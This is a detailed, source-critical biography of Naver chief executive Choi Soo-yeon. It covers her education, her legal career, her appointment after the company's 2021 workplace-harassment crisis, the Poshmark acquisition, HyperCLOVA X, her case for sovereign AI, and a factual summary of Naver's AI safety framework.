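# Choi Soo-yeon: career from Naver employee and lawyer to Naver chief executive

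## Engineering student, Naver employee and lawyer, 2000–2019

Choi Soo-yeon (최수연, born in Gwangju in November 1981) is a South Korean lawyer and business executive. She has been chief executive of Naver, the country's largest internet company, since March 2022. She first worked there from 2005 to 2009, when it was called NHN. She then trained as a lawyer, practised at the Seoul firm Yulchon, and returned to Naver in 2019.

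Naver runs South Korea's leading search portal. Lee Hae-jin founded it in 1999 out of an internal project at Samsung, according to Gordon (2024) in *The CEO leading 'Korea's Google' in its battle against Big Tech*. Most of its money comes from advertisers and merchants. Naver reported 2023 revenue of 9.67 trillion won in its *有価証券報告書* (2024), the annual securities report it files in Japan. The search platform, which sells search and display advertising, brought in 37 per cent of that, commerce 26 per cent, content such as online comics 18 per cent, payments and other financial services 14 per cent, and cloud computing under 5 per cent. By 2025 revenue had reached 12 trillion won and operating profit 2.2 trillion, according to the company's half-year report, cited by Jeong Yu-rim (2026) in *최수연 네이버 대표, 상반기 보수 26억원⋯이해진 의장 16억원*. The company began as Naver.com Corporation, became NHN Corporation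 in 2001, and took the name Naver in August 2013, when it split off its online games business. The games company now trades as NHN, but the NHN that first employed Choi is today's Naver.

### Seoul National University and NHN

Choi majored in earth and environmental systems engineering and in media and communication at Seoul National University. Naver's filing lists both majors, as does reporter Yuri Choi's *'MZ Leader' Naver Choi Soo-yeon VS 'Crew Eldest' Kakao Hong Eun-taek*, a comparison of two rival chief executives. Other sources name the engineering degree differently. KED Global's *Millennial woman takes reins as Naver CEO* (2022) calls it "earth and environmental sciences", which is the name of a separate school in the university's College of Natural Sciences. KED Global also places her in the engineering college, so this is probably a translation error.

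Clay's *Who is the CEO of Naver?* (2024) gives Choi's field as "civil engineering", which is fairly close. The department, 지구환경시스템공학부, combined civil engineering, urban engineering and the engineering of underground resources, and its English name at the time was the School of Civil, Urban and Geosystem Engineering. "Earth and environmental systems engineering", the literal translation of the Korean name, is the better term because it matches Naver's own account and the wording in Asia Economy's *81-Year-Born Female ‘Convergent Leader’ Appointed as Naver Chief*.

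According to Clay, a company that sells business-contact data, Choi studied for her degree between 2000 and 2005 and interned at the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, from August 2004 to February 2005. Clay's page is the only source for several dates in her early career, and no other profile mentions the internship. The page needs to be used with care because it correctly describes Choi as the second woman to run Naver in one place but as the first in another.

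She joined NHN in 2005 and worked in its public relations and marketing teams. The company was growing fast, and Gordon recounts that by the middle of that decade Naver had overtaken the web portal Daum and come to dominate Korean search. According to Clay, she started as an intern, but Clay's own list of her posts gives only "assistant manager" from February 2005 to February 2009. Yuri Choi describes her as a regular employee and as the first Naver chief executive to have entered through open recruitment, the competitive hiring rounds in which large Korean companies take on new graduates. The intern account is therefore doubtful, or at most describes her first few months.

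Her day-to-day work there is largely unrecorded. The profiles list her teams and dates, but no campaign, product launch or crisis that she handled. Chae Seon-ju, a press office colleague who later became a Naver director, remembered her and recruited her back to the company ten years on.

Her departure is better documented. In February 2009 Choi, then 27, called on Hong Eun-taek, the 45-year-old head of NHN's media and editorial group, to tell him that she was resigning. She said she thought it polite to take her leave of "a company elder". Hong had been a newspaper journalist for 16 years before he moved into the internet business, and he later joined Kakao, an internet company founded by a former Naver executive. Thirteen years after that visit, the two were running rival companies. Yuri Choi published the story in 2023 and does not say which of the two told it. The date, at least, is credible,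 because it agrees with Clay's and falls just before the Korean academic year, which begins in March.

### Yonsei and the first bar examination

Until March 2009, people became lawyers in South Korea by passing the state judicial examination and then spending two years at the Judicial Research and Training Institute, a school under the Supreme Court. In the 2000s about 1,000 people a year passed, from a field of well over ten thousand, and many candidates spent years studying full-time. In 2007 parliament passed an act that created graduate law schools, roughly modelled on American ones. Twenty-five universities opened them in March 2009, with a total of 2,000 places a year. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree in any subject, an aptitude test and a foreign language, and students spent three years at the schools before taking a new bar examination. The act reserved at least a third of each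 class for people whose first degree was not in law. The two systems ran side by side until the government held the last judicial examination in 2017.

People like Choi could become lawyers even before the reform, because the old examination did not require a law degree, and some candidates passed without one. Yulchon's *Choi Sungyou* profiles one of them, a partner who took a degree in anthropology in 1997 and finished at the training institute in 2001. Yulchon's *Choi Choonku* shows the more usual path, with a law degree in 1999 and the institute in 2002.

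The reform made leaving a job to become a lawyer far less risky for a 27-year-old with an engineering degree and four years of office work. Preparing for the old judicial examination could take several years, and most people failed it. Someone who left work for law school already had a place on a three-year course and a good chance of qualifying at the end. About 87 per cent of candidates passed the first new bar examination, in January 2012.

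Choi attended law school at Yonsei University, a private university in Seoul. According to KoreaWho's *Choi Soo-yeon* (2025), she passed "the first bar exam in Korea". This must mean the first exam for law-school graduates, held in January 2012, since Korea had been examining lawyers for decades. Only the class that entered in March 2009 could have finished the three-year course in time. That class sat its aptitude test in August 2008, six months before she said goodbye to Hong, so she must have planned the move while still at NHN.

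Yuri Choi writes that Choi Soo-yeon resigned to become a lawyer but quotes no reason for the choice, and the other profiles give none. Nothing Choi Soo-yeon is quoted as saying about these years suggests that she planned the sequence of engineering, communications and law, though some coverage of her appointment read it as a plan.

Naver's filing lists Choi's Yonsei degree as a master's degree in law, while Clay lists it as a "Doctor of Law (JD)". Both describe the same qualification. In Korean law it is a professional master's degree, which the law schools translate into English as Juris Doctor, after the American model.

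### Yulchon, Harvard and New York

Yulchon is one of South Korea's leading law firms. KED Global reports that Choi specialised there in mergers and acquisitions, capital markets and corporate governance. The three fields overlap, and corporate lawyers often work in all of them.

In an acquisition, the buyer's lawyers first review the target's contracts, licences, disputes, tax position and employment terms for liabilities that would lower the price or stop the deal. They then help decide whether to buy the shares, buy selected assets or merge the two companies, and draft the agreement. The agreement sets the price, the seller's guarantees about the state of the business, and the conditions both sides must meet before payment. Competition authorities may also have to approve the deal. A Yulchon lawyer interviewed for Herald Business' *M&A Rising Stars* called the work a "comprehensive art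 form" because a large deal requires coordinating tax, competition and labour questions along with the price. Choi later dealt with such questions as the client, when Naver bought the American resale platform Poshmark under her leadership.

Capital markets lawyers help companies raise money by selling shares or bonds, and check what the companies tell investors. For Naver's 2024 filing in Japan, for example, Yulchon supplied a legal opinion that Naver exists lawfully as a Korean company and that the document describes Korean law correctly in all important respects. Choi had left the firm almost five years earlier, and no source links her to any work for Naver during her time there.

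Governance work concerns who may decide what inside a company. Korean law, for example, requires a listed company with assets of 2 trillion won or more to have at least three outside directors. It also caps the largest shareholder's votes at 3 per cent of the shares when shareholders elect certain audit committee members. Lawyers in this field advise boards on such rules and on what happens when a founder, a pension fund and small investors disagree.

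Published sources give Choi's fields of practice but do not name any transaction she worked on. That is normal for a junior or mid-level lawyer, since firms tend to credit deals to the partners who lead them, and Naver's filing lists her as an attorney at Yulchon without mentioning a partnership. There is also no public record of her clients, the size of her deals or her part in the negotiations.

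Choi practised at Yulchon before she studied at Harvard Law School. Clay lists her at Yulchon continuously from March 2012 to November 2019, with overlapping periods at Harvard in 2017–18 and at Kobre & Kim, an American disputes and investigations firm, from September 2018 to February 2019. The UN Global Compact, the United Nations' corporate sustainability initiative, dates her Harvard degree to 2018 in its announcement that she was joining its board, and Naver's filing lists Yonsei, Yulchon and Harvard in that order. KED Global and Asia Economy mention Harvard straight after Yonsei, which can make it look as if she went directly from one to the other.

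Study leave is the most likely explanation for the overlap. After lawyers have practised for some years, large Korean firms commonly send them to an American law school for a year and then to a foreign firm, while continuing to employ them. The Legal 500's *So Yeon Yoon*, an entry in a directory of lawyers, describes an almost identical path. Yoon took an engineering degree at Seoul National University, qualified in Korea in 2012 after law school, and was at Yulchon continuously from 2012 to 2022. During that time she completed a Harvard LL.M. (Master of Laws) in 2018 and worked at the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell the same year. She was admitted to practise in New York in 2019 and later also worked at Naver, as a legal director.

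Two other details support Clay's dates for Choi. She could hardly have started at Yulchon as a lawyer before the spring of 2012, when the results of the first bar examination came out. Yuri Choi wrote in 2023 that Choi Soo-yeon's career was evenly split between Naver and Yulchon, and her four years at NHN and a little over three back at Naver come close to the seven years and eight months that Clay gives for the law firm. Clay is the only source for her stint at Kobre & Kim, which fits the rest of the record but is the least certain part of her legal career.

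Korean lawyers often use the LL.M., a one-year degree, to qualify for the New York bar. New York requires most lawyers trained in civil-law countries, including Korea, to complete an LL.M. at an approved American school before taking its bar exam. KoreaWho and Asia Economy both report that Choi is licensed in New York, but neither says when she qualified. She presumably did so after completing her LL.M. in 2018, and she had the licence by November 2021, when Asia Economy profiled her.

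English-language profiles tend to mention Harvard and omit Yonsei. Fortune's *Choi Soo-yeon* introduces her as "Harvard Law–trained", and the UN Global Compact mentions only Yulchon and Harvard. Gordon describes "a Harvard-educated M&A lawyer" who joined Naver in 2019, which also omits her first four years at the company. These statements are accurate, but together they give the wrong idea of how she became a lawyer. An American LL.M. does not confer the right to practise in Korea. Choi gained that right through Yonsei and the 2012 examination, and had practised for about five years before she went to Harvard.

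She left Yulchon in late 2019 to return to Naver. She later told colleagues that the search company she remembered had become a technology business expanding abroad, and that she had wanted to "bet my life" on it. The profiles do not quote her reasons for any of her earlier moves.

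## Return to Naver and appointment as chief executive, 2019–2022

### Global Business Support

Choi rejoined Naver in November 2019 as head of its Global Business Support division. According to Bu's *Who is the 'Post Han Seongsuk'*, she became an unregistered executive in March 2020. In Korean companies, unregistered executives have executive rank but no seat on the board.

Naver was expanding abroad quickly in those years. It put Line, its Japanese messaging service, into a joint venture with SoftBank that also controls Yahoo Japan. In 2021 it bought Wattpad, a Canadian platform for user-submitted fiction, for $600 million, and invested 115 million euros in Wallapop, a second-hand marketplace in Barcelona.

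Naver gave its fullest official account of Choi's work when it announced her nomination in November 2021, crediting her with "supporting" its various businesses at home and abroad. No published source names a deal that she handled. In the same announcement, Naver credited Kim Nam-sun, who had run corporate development, investment and acquisitions since August 2020, with leading the Wattpad purchase and a share swap with the retailers E-Mart and Shinsegae. Dealmaking was therefore mainly Kim's job, at least once he held that role. Choi's division probably did legal and organisational work related to the foreign businesses, which would suit her training, but Naver has not described its tasks in detail.

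Press accounts describe a larger role for her. KED Global's *Millennial tapped to head online giant Naver* (2021) described her as "spearheading" the company's global expansion, and Yuri Choi wrote that she had proved her ability in overseas investment. Neither gives an example. In a May 2023 letter to shareholders, published by Naver, Choi disclosed a bonus of 500 million won for 2021, earned as head of the division. Naver bases such bonuses on annual targets that include revenue and operating earnings, so the amount is weak evidence about any particular piece of work.

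Her work brought her close to Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, who had left the board in 2018 and was now Global Investment Officer. He advised on foreign ventures and helped manage the SoftBank joint venture. KED Global describes Choi as working under him, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *New Naver CEO is young and a woman* reported that she was said to have earned his trust. There is no record of how the two divided the work. Yuri Choi also writes that Naver had identified her as a strong candidate for the top job as early as 2019. That claim appeared after she got the job, and she spent only the last two months of 2019 at the company, so it may reflect hindsight.

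### The crisis of 2021

In May 2021 a Naver developer in his 40s died by suicide. A note presumed to be his described extreme stress from workplace bullying and named several people, according to The Korea Times' *Naver under investigation over worker's suicide* (2023). The company's union began its own inquiry and petitioned the labour ministry for a special inspection, which started on 9 June.

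Naver's risk management committee announced on 25 June that some executives had harassed staff, and the company disciplined those involved. Choi In-hyuk resigned as chief operating officer the same day but stayed on as head of the payments subsidiary Naver Financial, Bu reported in *Disciplinary Actions for Those Involved in Naver Employee Death Incident*. He had joined Naver in 1999, had known Lee since their time at Samsung SDS, and had once been a strong candidate for chief executive. The union then asked the National Pension Service, Naver's largest shareholder, to seek his dismissal from the subsidiary too.

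Lee wrote to all employees on 30 June that he and the management bore the greatest responsibility, and that disciplining one or two people would not solve a problem with the whole company's culture. He called for more decentralised authority and "younger and newer leaders", and supported a year-end deadline. Bu quotes him in *Naver's Lee Hae-jin Apologizes for Employee Death* as attributing the plan to the board, on which he no longer sat.

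The labour ministry published its findings on 27 July, confirming that the developer's direct superior, an executive, had repeatedly abused him verbally, shut him out of decisions and overloaded him with work. Several employees had complained about the executive, so the ministry concluded that Naver knew of the problem and had broken its legal duty to investigate. Its inspectors also found that Naver had dismissed clear cases of harassment reported through its internal channel. In a survey of 1,982 employees below executive rank, 52.7 per cent said they had experienced harassment in the previous six months. Of those, 44.1 per cent had mostly endured it alone and only 6.9 per cent had reported it to a superior or a company counselling department, according to Moon, in *Ministry of Employment*. The ministry also found that Naver had failed to pay 8.67 billion won in overtime, night and holiday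 allowances over three years, and said it would refer the violations to prosecutors.

Naver apologised again but disputed part of this. In a statement quoted by Kang in *Naver*, the company said it had acted on every actual report of harassment, sometimes with help from outside labour law firms, and had not treated a complainant unfavourably.

The chief executive was Han Seong-sook, a former journalist and search specialist who had run Naver since March 2017. Shareholders had renewed her term for three years in March 2020. On 6 October she apologised before a committee of the National Assembly, where members asked why Naver had dismissed five harassment reports since the law on workplace harassment took effect in July 2019. One member complained that Choi In-hyuk had moved to an affiliate when he should have been fired, according to Kang, Boo and Moon's *"Sorry for Workplace Harassment"...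 Naver's Han Seong-suk Bowing Her Head* (2021). Han told the Assembly that month that she meant to change Naver's structure and leadership by the end of the year.

The death was the immediate cause of the change, but the company had other reasons for it. Han ran Naver with the chiefs of finance, communications and operations, and board chairman Byun Dae-gyu said the business had grown too large and complex for four people to manage. The government was also tightening its control of large internet platforms. In October, Naver still called reports that Han had offered to resign "groundless", but admitted that it was reviewing "various scenarios", according to Yi (2021), in *Naver says leadership change is under review*.

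Han handed over in March 2022, a year before her term was due to end in March 2023, and moved to Naver's European business. Several reports gave the gap as a year and four months because they counted from the announcement in November 2021. Han later entered government and has been South Korea's prime minister since July 2026.

### The choice of a successor

A board committee reviewed the candidates that autumn. According to Oh's *Naver Likely to Discuss Replacing CEO Han Seong-suk Next Week*, Naver normally chooses its next chief executive several months before the annual shareholders' meeting in March, so a decision in November followed its usual schedule.

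On the morning of the board meeting, Bu named Choi as the leading candidate. The other candidates were Park Sang-jin, the finance chief; Chae Seon-ju, the communications chief; and the heads of three "companies-in-company", Naver's name for its semi-independent business units. All five held more conventional posts for a future chief executive than Choi did. But Park and Chae belonged to the group of four that the board wanted to replace, and Chae had been responsible for personnel when the developer died.

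The board nominated Choi on 17 November 2021, and management approved Kim Nam-sun as chief financial officer at the same time. Kim was 43 and, like Choi, had studied engineering at Seoul National University and law at Harvard. He had practised at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore before spending ten years in investment banking and private equity.

The board said Choi had shown she could solve problems and had a deep understanding of global strategy and markets. It also valued her "balanced internal and external perspective", since she had joined as a graduate recruit and then spent a decade elsewhere. An executive at another internet company told Korea JoongAng Daily that someone who had left and come back could see the company more objectively. The board's first two reasons would fit almost any senior manager, but the third is particular to Choi and met the need for someone who knew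 Naver but had played no part in the old leadership.

The two nominees ran a "Transition Taskforce" to form a new management team, reorganise the company and improve its culture. Han and her colleagues stayed until the end of March 2022 to help with the handover. In the meantime Choi met about 400 employees, face to face according to KED Global, to hear what they thought was wrong with Naver. Kang and Lee report in *Launched 'Choi Su-yeon'... Sailing as a 'Global Naver'* that she and Kim also held discussions with staff online. No one has published a record of what the employees told her.

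### The votes of 14 March 2022

Shareholders elected Choi to the board at the annual meeting on 14 March 2022, and the board then appointed her chief executive for three years. In her speech she promised faster growth abroad and new businesses beyond Line and Webtoon, Naver's online comics service. Her first task, though, was to restore a corporate culture "based on trust and autonomy", Naver (2022) reported. She told journalists afterwards that she would write to employees first and announce measures against harassment within the week.

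Those measures included a committee under the board to investigate harassment and a system that stops employees from working beyond the legal limit on hours. Choi also raised the salary budget by 10 per cent and offered up to six months' unpaid leave to staff with more than three years' service. Kang reports in *Naver's Choi Su-yeon Administration Gains Momentum in Reform Efforts* that all this was in place by mid-April. She later let employees choose between working at home and in the office. In 2024, Choi told Gordon that there had been "a lack of trust in the systems, leadership, and board".

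Another employee died by suicide in September 2022, while on maternity leave. Her family said that Naver had mistreated her at work. An internal investigation found no evidence of harassment, and a company spokesperson told Gordon that the labour ministry had been unable to confirm the family's claims.

Choi was the second woman to run Naver, after Han, and described herself in her 2023 letter as the company's "second (and consecutive) female CEO". The UN Global Compact calls her Naver's "youngest non-founder CEO". Lee, a founder, was in his early thirties when he ran the new company in 1999. Choi was 40 when she took office, as her birthday is in November. Naver's announcement gave her age as 41, apparently by subtracting her year of birth from 2022.

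### Doubts about experience and independence

Choi had been back at Naver for just over two years when the board chose her, and she had never run one of its main businesses. Bu reported criticism that she lacked the experience to lead a company with annual revenue of about 5 trillion won. Asia Economy reported that only six of Naver's 120 executives were younger than Choi, and quoted an industry insider who expected some of them to wonder "how much she really knows about Naver". Her age was less unusual in the wider industry, where Naver's rival Kakao had appointed a 35-year-old chief executive some years before.

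A Naver official answered by repeating the board's praise for her problem-solving and her grasp of the business. Choi herself replied in a message Naver published in April 2022. She presented her age as an advantage, saying that having grown up as an internet user would help in developing services. She added that a leader should stand at the "center" of the organisation rather than "above" it, as a "focal point" for businesses that already had capable managers. This was a sensible way for a newcomer to work with more than a hundred older executives, though it did not make up for her lack of experience in running a business.

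The second doubt was whether Lee would still control the company. A source familiar with Naver told Asia Economy that it was "fundamentally under Lee Hae-jin's direct control" and that a young lawyer as chief executive would renew its image while leaving his dominance intact. The source was anonymous and offered no evidence, but other facts supported the claim. Chae Seon-ju, who had recruited Choi, joined the board with her in March 2022 as its only other executive director. In *Chae Seon-ju, 'Lee Hae-jin's Trusted Aide' Joining the Board*, Kang described Chae's appointment as Lee's way of supplying the experience that new leaders lacked. Some employees who owned shares voted against Chae because she had been responsible for personnel.

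In her 2023 letter, Choi wrote that Lee owned less than 4 per cent of Naver and had no "nominal or de facto control". The National Pension Service held about 9 per cent and the American fund manager BlackRock about 5 per cent. Five of the seven directors were independent, and Choi said authority lay entirely with the board and the managers it appointed. South Korea's competition regulator, however, had designated Lee in 2017 as the person who controls the Naver group, a status that depends on actual influence as well as shares.

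Her figures show that Lee could not outvote other shareholders, but not how much weight his advice carried with managers who had worked for him for years. In the same letter, she credits him with strategic counsel on many of Naver's growth initiatives, including one acquisition made after she took over. The public record suggests that he had a good deal of influence over the choice of leadership in 2021, but it does not show that he directed Choi's decisions afterwards. He returned to the board as its chairman in March 2025.

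Choi In-hyuk, the former chief operating officer, gave up his last post in the group in April 2022, and a Naver official said that "a true generational change" was being completed. In a union vote announced in May 2025, 98.82 per cent opposed the company's proposal to bring him back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Union Says 98.82% Oppose Return of Former COO Choi Inhyuk*. He returned anyway, and in March 2026 the union was still protesting that Naver had disclosed no standards for the decision, Digital Today reported.

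## First term: acquisitions, HyperCLOVA X and sovereign AI, 2022–2025

### Growth abroad and the Poshmark purchase

Choi called her plan for foreign growth "Global 3.0". Naver had mostly taken single services abroad, and she wanted it to build groups of connected businesses instead. Her targets, as Yuri Choi reported in January 2023, were 1 billion users worldwide and 15 trillion won in annual revenue within five years. Naver then had about 700 million monthly users across all its services and annual revenue of about 8 trillion won. Revenue passed 10 trillion won in 2024, which Fortune calls a first for a Korean internet company. It reached 12 trillion won in 2025 and would have to grow by about 12 per cent a year to reach 15 trillion in 2027. Coverage of her first term does not include a later user total to compare with the 1 billion target.

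Choi asked staff to call her "Sooyeon" and turned up unannounced at an orientation for new employees. She named the choice between working from home and working in the office "Connected Work". It is hard to tell whether bullying became rarer, because accounts of her reforms describe new rules and meetings but cite no new survey of employees.

Choi's first acquisition, Poshmark, was also Naver's largest. Poshmark is an American platform where people sell second-hand clothes to one another, and follow, like and share each other's listings as they would on a social network. The board approved the purchase on 3 October 2022, and Naver completed it in January 2023.

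Choi explained the purchase of Poshmark the next day on a conference call that Naver published. She said that sales between consumers suited a company that did not want to own warehouses and stock, that fashion was among the fastest-growing parts of online retail, and that buying the North American leader would quickly give Naver a position there. She wanted to combine shopping with social networking in what she called "Community Commerce". Kim Nam-sun, the chief financial officer, said Poshmark had sold goods worth $1.8 billion in 2021 and kept about a fifth of that as fees, for revenue of $326 million. He set targets of 20 per cent annual revenue growth for three years and a positive operating margin in 2024, before depreciation and some other costs.

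Naver paid $17.90 a share for Poshmark, 15 per cent above the last closing price, according to the companies' joint announcement. That valued the business at $1.2 billion excluding its cash, and Naver paid about $1.6 billion including it. Fortune noted that the price per share was less than half of what investors had paid when Poshmark went public in January 2021.

Investors disliked the Poshmark deal. Naver's shares fell 7.5 per cent in Seoul on the day of the call while the market rose 2.3 per cent, according to *S.Korea's Naver buys U.S. Poshmark in $1.2 billion deal* (Joyce Lee, 2022). An analyst at eBest Investment & Securities asked "Why now?", since platform companies had lost their appeal after the pandemic and the won was at its weakest against the dollar since 2009. Choi replied that in a fast-changing market "not doing anything can mean losing long-term value".

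An analyst named Jung told Asia Economy that Naver was paying about 3.2 times Poshmark's expected 2022 sales, and that only a lasting recovery in growth would justify the price. Poshmark's revenue had grown by about 25 per cent in 2021 but only by a low double-digit rate in early 2022, and its losses had widened. Kim's 20 per cent target therefore assumed that Poshmark would regain most of its lost growth rate. By January 2023 Naver's shares had fallen 40 per cent since Choi's appointment. Her decisions explain only part of the fall, because technology shares were falling worldwide. Naver still made a record operating profit in 2023, its first year as Poshmark's owner.

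The decision appears to have been Choi Soo-yeon's, though it needed board approval. Yuri Choi writes that Lee Hae-jin gave "unseen support" but that Choi Soo-yeon made the final choice.

In 2024 Choi had to defend a foreign business she had inherited, Naver's half of the joint venture with SoftBank that controls LY Corporation, the operator of Line and Yahoo Japan. After a data leak that began in systems connected to Naver's cloud business, Japan's communications ministry told LY in March 2024 to review its capital ties with Naver, and many South Koreans saw this as pressure to sell. Choi became Naver's public voice in the dispute. On an earnings call in May she called the ministry's request highly unusual and said Naver would decide based on its own long-term strategy. In July she told a National Assembly committee that Naver did not plan to sell in the short term. *Naver to drive greater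 transformation with AI at its core* reports that she looked back on the dispute in a message about her plans for 2025. Her part in the talks with SoftBank is not on record. Naver still held its stake when her first term ended.

### HyperCLOVA X and a company reorganised around AI

Naver introduced its large language model HyperCLOVA in 2021, under Choi's predecessor, Han Seong-sook, and claimed to have trained it on 6,500 times as much Korean data as OpenAI's GPT-3. Choi turned this research into products and later organised the company around them. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released eight months after she took office, made this work urgent.

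She presented the successor, HyperCLOVA X, at Naver's DAN 23 conference on 24 August 2023. It came with a chatbot, CLOVA X, which could use Naver's other services through add-ons called "skills", and a search service, CUE:, which could answer long questions from current sources. In her speech, published by Naver, Choi argued that search and generative AI share the purpose of working out what a user wants and supplying it. She said that decades of running search, shopping and booking services had therefore prepared Naver for the new technology. She told reporters that Naver would earn money from business customers first, according to Asia Economy's *The Most Korean AI of Naver*.

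The Korea Times (2023) reported that Choi put Naver's spending on AI over the previous five years at about 1 trillion won (some $754 million). According to both that article and Naver's English release, she said the company invested 22 per cent of its "operating profit" in research and development. This is probably a mistranslation of "operating revenue", which Korean accounts often use to mean revenue. In later statements, Naver gave the figure as 20 to 25 per cent of revenue, a far larger sum than the same share of operating profit.

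Baek (2023) reports in *Users split over Naver's new generative AI service* that early users found CLOVA X more accurate than foreign chatbots but weaker on questions that called for creativity.

In April 2024 Choi replaced Naver's five companies-in-company, through which it had run its main businesses for nine years, with 12 specialised units covering technology, business services and content. Three new committees under Choi took charge of management, products and technology, and staff development. According to Naver, she told employees that the old system "needed to transform" because AI was blurring the boundaries between businesses. If one model was to serve search, shopping and advertising, those businesses could no longer develop AI separately.

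The change also gave her more power. Asia Economy's *Naver Simplifies Job Titles to C-Level and Leaders* reports that Naver abolished the posts of company-in-company head and "responsibility leader", leaving only top executives and "leaders", and interprets this as Choi's attempt to oversee every unit directly. She had been reducing the scope of the companies-in-company since she took office, according to *Naver plans to restructure CIC organizations in April*. Two years after describing a leader as a "focal point" for capable managers, she had removed a layer of their authority. Of all the changes in her first term, this is the one most clearly tied to her in the record.

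The reorganisation prepared the way for "on-service AI", Naver's name for building AI into its existing products. Choi announced it in her keynote at the DAN 24 conference on 11 November 2024, saying, according to Naver, that AI would go into all the company's services. The heads of the product divisions then presented their plans. Search would gain AI Briefing, a summary above the ordinary results that links to many sources. Advertisers would get ADVoost, a system that chooses whom to show an advertisement to. In a trial on the Naver app's home feed, ADVoost raised the share of people who clicked by about 40 per cent and cut the cost of each click by 28 per cent, according to Naver, which sells the advertisements. Choi also promised a fund of 1 trillion won over six years to support Korea's AI industry and the small businesses and creators on Naver's platform.

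On-service AI was a sensible choice for a company with Naver's means, because an AI summary inside Naver Search reached tens of millions of existing users, while a stand-alone chatbot had to compete directly with ChatGPT. AI Briefing opened to the public on 27 March 2025, the day after shareholders gave Choi a second term, as Asia Economy's *CEO Choi Su-yeon at the General Meeting* reported.

### Her case for sovereign AI

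Naver uses the term "sovereign AI" for models and infrastructure that fit a country's language and culture and that the country can control. Choi made her fullest argument for it at a business forum on Jeju island in July 2024. Naver's *CEO Choi Soo-yeon takes part in panel discussion* summarises her argument.

Choi argued that the world needed many AI models, each with knowledge of its own region. A search engine puts the likeliest answer at the top but shows other documents and opinions below it, so the user can choose, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer chosen by the model. Yet "there is no one single answer to anything in the world", she said, and a good answer often depends on a region's history and culture. If a few large American companies supplied everyone's models, their answers would crowd out the others. She said a model that was merely fluent in many languages would remain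 "foreigner-like", unlike one with regional knowledge, and attributed this contrast to a conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

In an interview with Gordon three months earlier, she had said that the world was heading for "only one or two search companies and one or two commerce companies", and that Naver was fighting this. She also said it was "not healthy to rely on just one company" for chips, and confirmed with a smile that she meant Nvidia.

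On Jeju, Choi openly described sovereign AI as Naver's way to compete with far richer companies. Naver could sell its technology to governments and businesses that wanted an alternative, and it was already working with the oil company Saudi Aramco on an Arabic model. Asia Economy's *Only Sovereign AI Survives* called this a niche strategy in August 2024 and reported a general view that visible results were unlikely in the short term.

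Lee had made nearly the same argument at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months before Choi spoke on Jeju, and no source shows which of them developed it.

Her premise about single answers is sound, but it doesn't support everything she concluded from it. A Korean chatbot also gives one answer, so if most South Koreans relied on Naver's model, they would get a more Korean answer but no wider choice of views. AI Briefing addresses that problem more directly than national models do because it links to many sources. The argument about dependence is also limited, because a country that buys its model from Naver still relies on a foreign supplier unless it can run and change the model itself.

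Foreign models were already good at Korean. Gordon cites studies in which HyperCLOVA X outperformed OpenAI's GPT in the language, but GPT-4 did better on KMMLU, a set of about 35,000 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams that researchers published in February 2024. GPT-4 answered about 60 per cent correctly and HyperCLOVA X about 53 per cent. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, cost half as much per unit of text as the previous model and needed far fewer units for the same Korean sentence. A Korean business that wanted a capable assistant could reasonably choose the American one. By March 2025 an industry observer quoted in *Naver founder returns as board chief amid push for sovereign AI leadership* said that Korean technology firms had "fallen significantly behind in AI".

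Naver argues that fluency and exam scores don't show whether a model meets its customers' needs. At the HyperCLOVA X launch, Choi said the model stood out because it understood Korea's social context, laws and systems in addition to natural Korean. Kim Yu-won, who runs the subsidiary Naver Cloud, expanded on this at an Nvidia conference in March 2025, in a speech that Naver published. He cited a service that phones elderly people who live alone to ask about their health, meals and sleep. He also described a system for Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power built on more than 40 years of the company's internal data, and another in development for the Bank of Korea.

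The security argument is the strongest part of this reply, and it is mainly Kim's. A nuclear operator may refuse to send its documents to an American company, however well that company's model handles Korean. But such customers are few compared with the businesses and consumers who can use any model. Neither Choi nor Kim answered the objection about price in these speeches. Naver later released a smaller model, HyperCLOVA X SEED, for free, which helps developers with costs but is not evidence that Naver's paid services are competitive.

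### Safety commitments

On 21 May 2024 Naver and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced at the AI Seoul Summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how they chose them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

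The next day Naver joined 13 other companies in the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader and less demanding promise. It covers watermarking AI-generated content, cooperating on international standards and sharing good safety practices, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* on 17 June 2024, well before the deadline. The framework covers two kinds of risk. "Loss of control" means that AI systems cause "severe disempowerment of the human species". "Misuse" means that people use a system to develop biochemical weapons or otherwise turn it against its original purpose.

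Naver committed to assessing "frontier" systems, the most capable ones that exist or will soon exist, for the risk of loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It used the computing power spent on training as a rough measure of performance. It set no schedule for less capable large models. Naver counted HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model in an August 2024 account of its safety work, so the three-month rule should have applied to it.

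For misuse, Naver asked whether a system had a general or a special purpose and how much it needed safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

Naver's Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group chose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

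The framework set out clearly when Naver would test and who would decide, but it set no measurable threshold for stopping a model. Naver did not define how much loss of control was too much, or how to tell a high need for safeguards from a low one. The Seoul commitments had called for such thresholds. Other companies' frameworks share this weakness, and many use words like "severe" without defining how to measure severity.

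No revision from 2025 has been found, but Naver published a very different version, *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), on 7 July 2026. It moves the focus from models to the services built on them and lists three groups to protect: users, the wider public, and the businesses and creators around AI services. For each group, it considers threats to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination. Naver applies the strictest treatment to services with a high potential impact in fields that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes as high-impact. It assesses these services before launch and keeps evaluating them afterwards.

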